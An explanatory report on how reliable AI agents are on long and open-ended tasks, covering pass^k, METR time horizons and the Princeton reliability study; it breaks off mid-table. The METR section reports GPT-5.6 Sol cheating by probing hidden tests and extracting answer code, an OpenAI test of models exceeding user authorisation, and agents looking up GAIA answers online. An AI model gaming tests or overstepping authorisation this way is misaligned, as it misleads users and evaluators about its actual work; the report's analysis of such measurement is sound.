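# How reliable AI agents are on long and open-ended tasks, and how much scaffolding helps

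## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", in the usual definition from the programmer Simon Willison. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, changing a file or issuing a refund, and the software around it carries out that action. The model then receives the result and chooses again, until it produces a final answer. Without that software, a language model can only take in text and produce text. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers and compile research.

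An agent can act differently each time it gets the same request, because a language model picks its words partly at random. It may book the right flight in the morning and the wrong one in the afternoon. So even if an agent can do a task, people can't necessarily count on it to do it every time.

### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a sample task in which an agent must fix a website that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent has three tools, one to read files, one to edit them and one to run the tests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works internally, and most agents work in much the same way.

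The software first sends the model one long text containing general instructions, a list of the tools and the user's request. The model outputs a request to read the file that handles logins. This request is also text, in an agreed format, because the model can't open files itself. The software opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the long text and sends the whole thing back. Next the model requests an edit, and the software makes it and records the result. The model then requests a test run. Suppose one test still fails because the edit handles an empty password but not a missing one. The software adds the failure message to the text, the model requests a second edit, and this time the tests pass. The model then writes a message to the user instead of another request, and the loop ends.

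A run is one such attempt from start to finish, and each action within it is a step. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions, memory and control flow, while the model chooses the next step. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" more narrowly, for the instructions and tool descriptions, and calls the program that drives the loop a "harness", but it says that many of these terms have no settled definition. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, and "scaffold" in that broad sense covers everything in the agent except the model. Any test score measures the model and scaffold together. A model that chooses well can still fail because the scaffold cut off the end of a file, and the score alone does not show which of the two caused the failure.

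The long text grows with every step, but each model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call. This limit is called the context window, and it covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message and use up the window, so the scaffold has to manage the space.

An agent's closing message can also be wrong. An agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends, and good tests check the outcome.

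### Capability and reliability

Capability is a simpler idea than reliability. It means whether the agent can do the task at all. Most published scores measure capability, because they report the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over many tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute usually reports its own results this way, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that such averages, used alone, can hide important nuances.

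Reliability takes more describing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, went through the practices of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and found four concerns in all of them:

- Consistency: the system does the same thing when someone runs it again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: small changes do not break it. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan", and should cope when a database returns its columns in a different order.
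- Predictability: its stated confidence matches its results, so that people can tell when to check.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: when it fails, the damage is limited. A list in the wrong order is a nuisance, while a deleted table of customer records may be a disaster.

None of these follows from capability, since a very capable agent can be erratic and a less capable one can be dependable within a narrow range of work. The Princeton group also found that reliability has improved more slowly than success rates.

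This definition of reliability is a little narrower than the everyday one because it measures consistency but not the success rate. An agent that fails every time would be perfectly consistent. People who call a colleague reliable usually mean that the colleague gets the work right and does so every time, so a useful measure has to include both success and consistency.

### Counting successes

The simplest measure is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed. Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, build on it.

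Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where wrong answers are easy to spot, such as code with a good set of tests, because you can generate ten programs and keep one that passes. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow the company's written policy, and a program compares the final database with the one correct result. Yao and colleagues wanted a number that falls when an agent is inconsistent, because a customer who is owed a refund isn't helped if the agent would have handled the case properly on another try.

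To estimate it, run each task n times and count the successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the formulas are:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs at a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes. Its estimated pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed, is therefore 15/70, or 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

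Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. Agent A always succeeds at the same eight and fails the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of succeeding at any task on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 41% |
| pass^4 divided by pass@1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

An ordinary benchmark table would give A and B the same score, but for most purposes A is much easier to use. A fails the same two tasks each time, so after a few trials its owner can give those two to somebody else and leave the other eight to A without checking the results. B's owner also expects two failures in every batch of ten but can't predict which tasks will fail, so somebody has to check all ten every time.

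B is better in one setting, where a test suite catches every failure with very little effort. B's owner can then rerun each task until it passes, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, and get all ten tasks done, while A never finishes its last two. The better agent therefore depends on how much effort checking takes. Anthropic similarly recommends using pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where consistency is essential.

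Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 that has since been superseded, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and Yao and colleagues put its pass^8 at about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it were like A, and only 2% if it were like B, with the same 61% chance on every task. GPT-4o evidently got some tasks right nearly every time, while its results on many others were partly luck.

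*CAST* (2026), on training agents to use tools over long tasks, still scores them with pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to get a consistency ratio like the one in the last row of the table.

An agent can get a perfect consistency ratio by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent on τ-bench that returns immediately without taking any action. It scored 38% on the airline tasks for every value of k, so its consistency ratio was 1. It passed these tasks because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Its score was slightly above the roughly 35% that GPT-4o achieved in single attempts at the airline tasks in 2024.

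Pass^k also covers only part of reliability. In τ-bench, the customer's situation stays the same from run to run and only the wording of the conversation varies, so a high score is evidence of consistency and a little robustness. The score provides almost no information about harm. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks because the final database is correct.

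### "Long" and "open-ended"

People call a task long in three senses. The first is how many minutes or hours a skilled person would need to do it. Researchers use this sense when they measure an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate. The second is the number of steps in the agent's run. The third is how long the agent runs, and *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets* (Ryhl, 2026) uses this sense when it describes agents "working hours on complex tasks".

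Human time, agent steps and running time often give different measures of a task's length. An agent may write a program in two minutes and five steps that would take a person an afternoon. Filling in a web form might take a person three minutes and an agent sixty steps, one for each click and keystroke. An agent that starts a slow simulation can run all night but take only a few steps. Human time is a reasonable guide to what the work is worth. Steps are probably a closer guide to the risk of error, since each one is another chance to go wrong. Running time is more useful for judging how long the agent may be working unsupervised. A claim that an agent "worked for eight hours" does not by itself show that it did as much work as a person would in eight hours.

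An open-ended task is one whose goal is loosely specified, or whose result no program can fully score. A request to survey the market for electric vans is open-ended because what counts as thorough depends on who is asking and why, experts may disagree about whether a report is complete, and the facts change while the agent works. Longer outputs also leave more room for mistakes, as Anthropic notes. The password repair is not open-ended, because two tests check most of what matters.

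Reliability is harder to define for open-ended work. Pass^k needs a verdict of success or failure on each run, and on open-ended work that verdict comes from a person or another model, who may be wrong. If an agent did acceptable work every time but the judge wrongly rejected one report in ten at random, the agent's measured pass^4, the chance that all four runs pass, would be 66%, entirely because of the judge's errors. Consistency also has to mean steady quality rather than identical output, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use.

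The line between the two kinds of task isn't always clear, either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

What counts as reliable depends on how much harm a failure does and whether someone checks the agent's work first. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish augmentation, where an agent helps a person who reviews its output, from automation, where it acts alone. They describe a reliability "discount" for augmentation, meaning that the agent can be less reliable because the reviewer catches some of its errors. If an agent gets one job in five wrong and its reviewer catches nine errors out of ten,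 2% of the finished work is faulty, compared with 20% without the reviewer. But reviewing takes time, and if it takes as long as doing the job, the agent has saved none.

Rabanser and colleagues think that in unattended, high-stakes work, how an agent fails matters until it is right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. They offer this range as a judgement and do not derive it. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day would get about one wrong every day at 99.9%, and about one every hundred days at 99.999%.

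Older industries set their targets according to how severe a failure would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequence. An NRC policy paper records a subsidiary goal of one reactor core damage event in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, gives a figure of one in 100,000 years for a large early release of radioactive material, which is worse.

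Aviation has a finer scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance for aircraft makers, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) matches each class of failure to a permitted frequency per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
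| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

If an agent's run lasted an hour, a 99.9% success rate would be good enough for a job where the worst outcome is minor, and 99.999% would be barely enough for a job where it is major. These thresholds are rough, since a failed run often harms nobody.

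The last row's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours applies to each way an aircraft's systems can fail catastrophically, although people often quote it as an overall target, as the Princeton group does. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which gives one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA also says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate.

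Aircraft makers reach such rates with parts that sometimes break. The guidance requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe therefore takes several failures at once, and engineers must check that those failures are independent.

The rules on pilots are the closest parallel to a person reviewing an agent's work. A manufacturer may count on the crew to catch a problem only after verifying that the aircraft gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in the time they have. Those conditions would be hard to meet in many arrangements for human review of agents. For example, if an agent changes forty files and reports success, the reviewer gets no warning of where to look.

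## How long are the tasks that current agents can complete?

The best agents of late 2026 can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, but they probably succeed at only about half of them. For an 80% success rate, the limit is perhaps a day's work. Both figures are rough and apply to self-contained tasks that a program can score.

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an agent succeeds half the time. When METR (2025) announced the paper, it explained that it measured length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

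### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks METR uses are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores each result. METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

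*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, notes that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

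METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold. It then runs the resulting agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent seems to have cheated, and human reviewers check those runs and change the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. It uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes:

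S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket (t/h)^b is 1 and S is one half. Rearranging gives the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

S / (1 − S) = (h/t)^b

So every doubling of a task's length divides the odds by 2^b. (Other curves can fit the same data, including ones in which the risk of failure builds up minute by minute.)

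The 80% horizon follows directly. A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Setting (h/t)^b = 4 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b = 1, and a little over a sixth of it when b = 0.8.

### From 50% to 80% and beyond

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, compared its two time horizons with those of earlier models. The table adds the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4 from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and the value of b calculated from each pair of horizons.

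| Model (2025) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 20 min | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |

With these values for GPT-5, the curve gives an 86% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent will sometimes finish a task several times longer than its horizon.

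The ratios in the table are probably a little too high. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely but can make the curve too flat. According to tdko, the correction lowered some recent 50% horizons by 10–20% and slightly raised the 80% horizons. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12 hours.

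Before the correction, commenters on the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* had wondered why the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was widening. Some of that widening may have been an artefact of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, a curve with a single b for all models predicts held-out results better than METR's version, which gives each model its own b. If b is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double at the same pace.

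At the success rates that unattended work would need, the formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute and a 99.9% horizon of under two seconds. The second figure is absurd, so the curve shouldn't be extended that far. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. For example, if the scoring program rejects correct work on one task in fifty, no agent can reach 99%.

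A 50% horizon also doesn't measure how consistent the agent is on each task. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a horizon does not mean

A note published by METR (2026) describes an agent's horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" it can replace with a 50% success rate. This is different from the agent's running time. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up.

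The work must also be serial. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR suggests thinking of the human in the comparison as a freelancer or a recent hire, because the people it timed had never seen the project before. Someone who has worked on the same code for years may get much more done in a day, so an eight-hour horizon does not imply that an agent can do that person's daily work.

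The figure also does not carry over to other kinds of work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people grade the work as a whole.

The same model's horizon can vary with how people run it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different set of tasks, without letting it write out any reasoning before its answer. Its 50% horizon on those tasks was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

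### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025 the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Critics pointed out that the recent part of the trend rested on little data. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where all the progress of 2025 was taking place.

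In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates on the new suite. All but the last predate the March correction, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
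| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% only because METR changed the tasks, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure. The change also made recent growth look faster. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for old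 models and raised those for new ones.

The human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) refitted the curves while treating those times as uncertain. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all the tasks look too short by the same factor scales every model's horizon equally and doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the trend.

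METR's chart may make the growth from GPT-4's few minutes to half an hour look more impressive than it was. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty barely increases between two and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So a model needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This problem does not affect the later growth, from about half an hour to many hours.

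### Why the measurements broke down at the top

A test can't measure the task length at which an agent fails half the time if the agent rarely fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the enlarged suite was "nearly saturated" by February 2026. The best agents could complete most of its tasks, so their results depended largely on the few they still failed.

Suppose b is 0.8 and, for simplicity, the estimate depends only on ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. An agent that solves five of them has a horizon of 16 hours, while one that solves eight has a horizon of about 90 hours. Solving three more tasks multiplies the estimate by more than five, and a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

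The lengths of the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing several skilled people on a task that takes days is slow and expensive, but without those measurements, an error in an expert's estimate causes an error in the time horizon of any model whose limit is near that length.

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Mythos could clearly do some very long tasks and was far ahead of the models of 2025, but these numbers alone aren't enough to rank it against Opus 4.6, because the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

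### How cheating changed one result by a factor of more than twenty

With so few informative tasks left, how METR treated runs in which the agent cheated also began to matter a great deal. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose details of the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

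METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not given |

The spread is so wide because nobody knows whether the agent could have done those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as failures may underestimate its ability, while counting them as successes is generous to an agent that went looking for the answer. Leaving them out avoids assuming either outcome, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

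METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The lowest figure fits that judgement best because, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out, it is roughly level with Opus 4.6's and below Mythos's. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

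METR's standard method seems right for someone who wants to rely on an agent. A customer who asks for a working program and gets one that only passes the tests has not received what they asked for, even if the agent might have succeeded if it hadn't cheated.

Greater ability doesn't seem to make a high rate of cheating inevitable. METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate, and training may too. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond what its user has authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a single test by the company that makes both models, and it covers overstepping in general rather than the particular tricks METR saw.

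### Measurements since September 2026

METR published a new suite of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

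GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The news site The Information reported both figures, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats them. They agree well with the older data, since going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to a 40-hour week in September is a doubling about every four months.

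Progress on this scale has been faster than informed forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as the 2025 models' rates do, its 80% horizon would be between seven and nine hours. This estimate extrapolates from older models, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably.

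Figures from inside the AI companies are far lower. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend would predict. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon on everyday work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

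Naam converted those longer horizons from scores on a general index of AI ability. METR did not measure them, so the conversion could account for some of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of it could come from impossible requests. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but employees may well ask for things that nobody could do. If 15% of their requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With b at 0.8, that alone would make its 80% horizon nearly six times shorter. That would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. The most likely cause of the rest is the messiness of real work.

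## Do agents that can do a task do it every time?

An agent that can do a task often, but not always, succeeds on every attempt. On most tasks, an agent either succeeds every time or fails every time. On the rest, the result changes from one run to the next, and such tasks are more common near the limit of what the agent can do. Researchers have to run an agent several times on each task to tell which kind it is.

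### The Princeton tests

The Princeton study that set out the four parts of reliability is also the most detailed test of them. In the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. The second is the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

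Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the arithmetic and the number of other users on the server. People often run agents at a higher temperature, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in the study.

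The researchers also tested the other three parts. For robustness, they wrote five rewordings of each instruction with help from GPT-4o. They also introduced faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data the tools returned. For predictability, they asked each agent after a run how confident it was that it had succeeded. For safety, they had a language model check the record of each run for broken rules.

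### How the consistency score works

If p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that books the right flight in four of five runs has p = 0.8, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. The table gives every possible score for five runs, along with the scores from an earlier version of the formula.

| Successes in five runs | Corrected score | Earlier score |
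|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 0 |

The earlier scores were wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the group's current results, explains that the group had measured the spread of the five results with a formula meant for estimating the spread of a larger population from a sample. With five pass-or-fail results, that formula gives a figure 1.25 times too high. Every task with mixed results then got a negative score, which the software replaced with zero. The early score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, and the consistency figures in the first version of the paper are too low. Four outside readers spotted the error.

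The corrected score still slightly overstates consistency. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of zero. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 17% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80.

### What two years of new models changed

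Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months of new releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. One possible reason is that τ-bench's customer service tasks follow set procedures, while GAIA's more open questions give agents more ways to go wrong.

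The gap between accuracy and reliability is partly due to how reliability is scored. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Even a poor agent gets a fairly high reliability score, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The difference between agents looks larger when measured from a perfect score: the best agent falls short by 0.13, less than half the worst agent's 0.31. The flat results on GAIA are therefore stronger evidence of slow progress than the narrow range of the overall score.

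The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency. An agent would score 0.84 if its five runs all agreed on three-quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. That is quite consistent for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but it would be a poor record for a system that pays refunds unattended.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more between runs. However, the four most accurate agents on the tracker also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, so the pattern does not always hold.

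Agents were also more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The amount of text and computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. These differences matter even when every run succeeds, because a company may need to audit how an agent reached a decision or predict what a month of the agent's work will cost.

When the group audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could read the answers in an accessible file, and that many had looked them up on websites that host copies of the test. The group blocked access to both sources. It also found that the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. Consistently failing these tasks made the agent perfectly consistent on them, for a reason unrelated to the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge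 that others could give quite different results.

The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether reliability has improved faster since mid-2026.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

Of the 15 agents on the tracker, 12 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when the researchers introduced tool faults. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, and agents kept between 76% and 96% of their normal level. The top-ranked agent was as accurate as normal with the tool faults, but lost 16% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions.

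Agents cope better with tool failures, such as a failed login, than with reworded requests. This is probably because they see an error message when a tool fails and can try again, but get no such signal when they misunderstand a request. Real customers phrase requests in many ways, so sensitivity to wording probably matters more in practice than run-to-run variation on identical instructions.

Agents have become better at estimating how likely they are to succeed. The tracker's calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. The bottom-ranked agent scores 0.36, a gap of 64 percentage points, and the top-ranked agent scores 0.93, a gap of 7 points.

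A perfectly calibrated agent may still give its owner no help in deciding which tasks to check. This happens if it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. The most accurate agent on the tracker has 80% accuracy but a discrimination score of only 0.54. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

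### Easy questions, asked again and again

Agents might vary on GAIA simply because its questions are hard for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested for inconsistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three close variants that need the same skill but might change the names or layout. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. They then calculated each model's chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

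The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They got all 16 answers right for 86% of families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in 16 tries, so by that generous standard their failures were lapses in consistency. The least consistent model got all 16 right for only 19% of families, although it solved nearly all of them at least once.

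Even so, 86% is much higher than it would be if errors were independent. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would then get 16 in a row for only 61% of families, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Most were errors of perception rather than reasoning. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text.

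These failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. Individual human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and all four were right on only 63%. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers for 16 answers in a row, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

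The exam tests models without tools or a scaffold, and each question takes a single reply. An agent could sometimes avoid these errors, for instance by writing a program to count letters. But an agent that works through websites or documents has to read many screens and charts in one run, and misreading one can cause errors in every later step.

### Consistency on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents become less reliable as tasks get longer. They gave 396 tasks to 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs. The figures below come from the simpler scaffold. The other added a notepad for memory, which did not help any of the models on long tasks.

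The first results column shows the average success rate. The other three show partial credit, from 0 to 1, for the parts of each task that the agents got right.

| Time a person would need | Success rate | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
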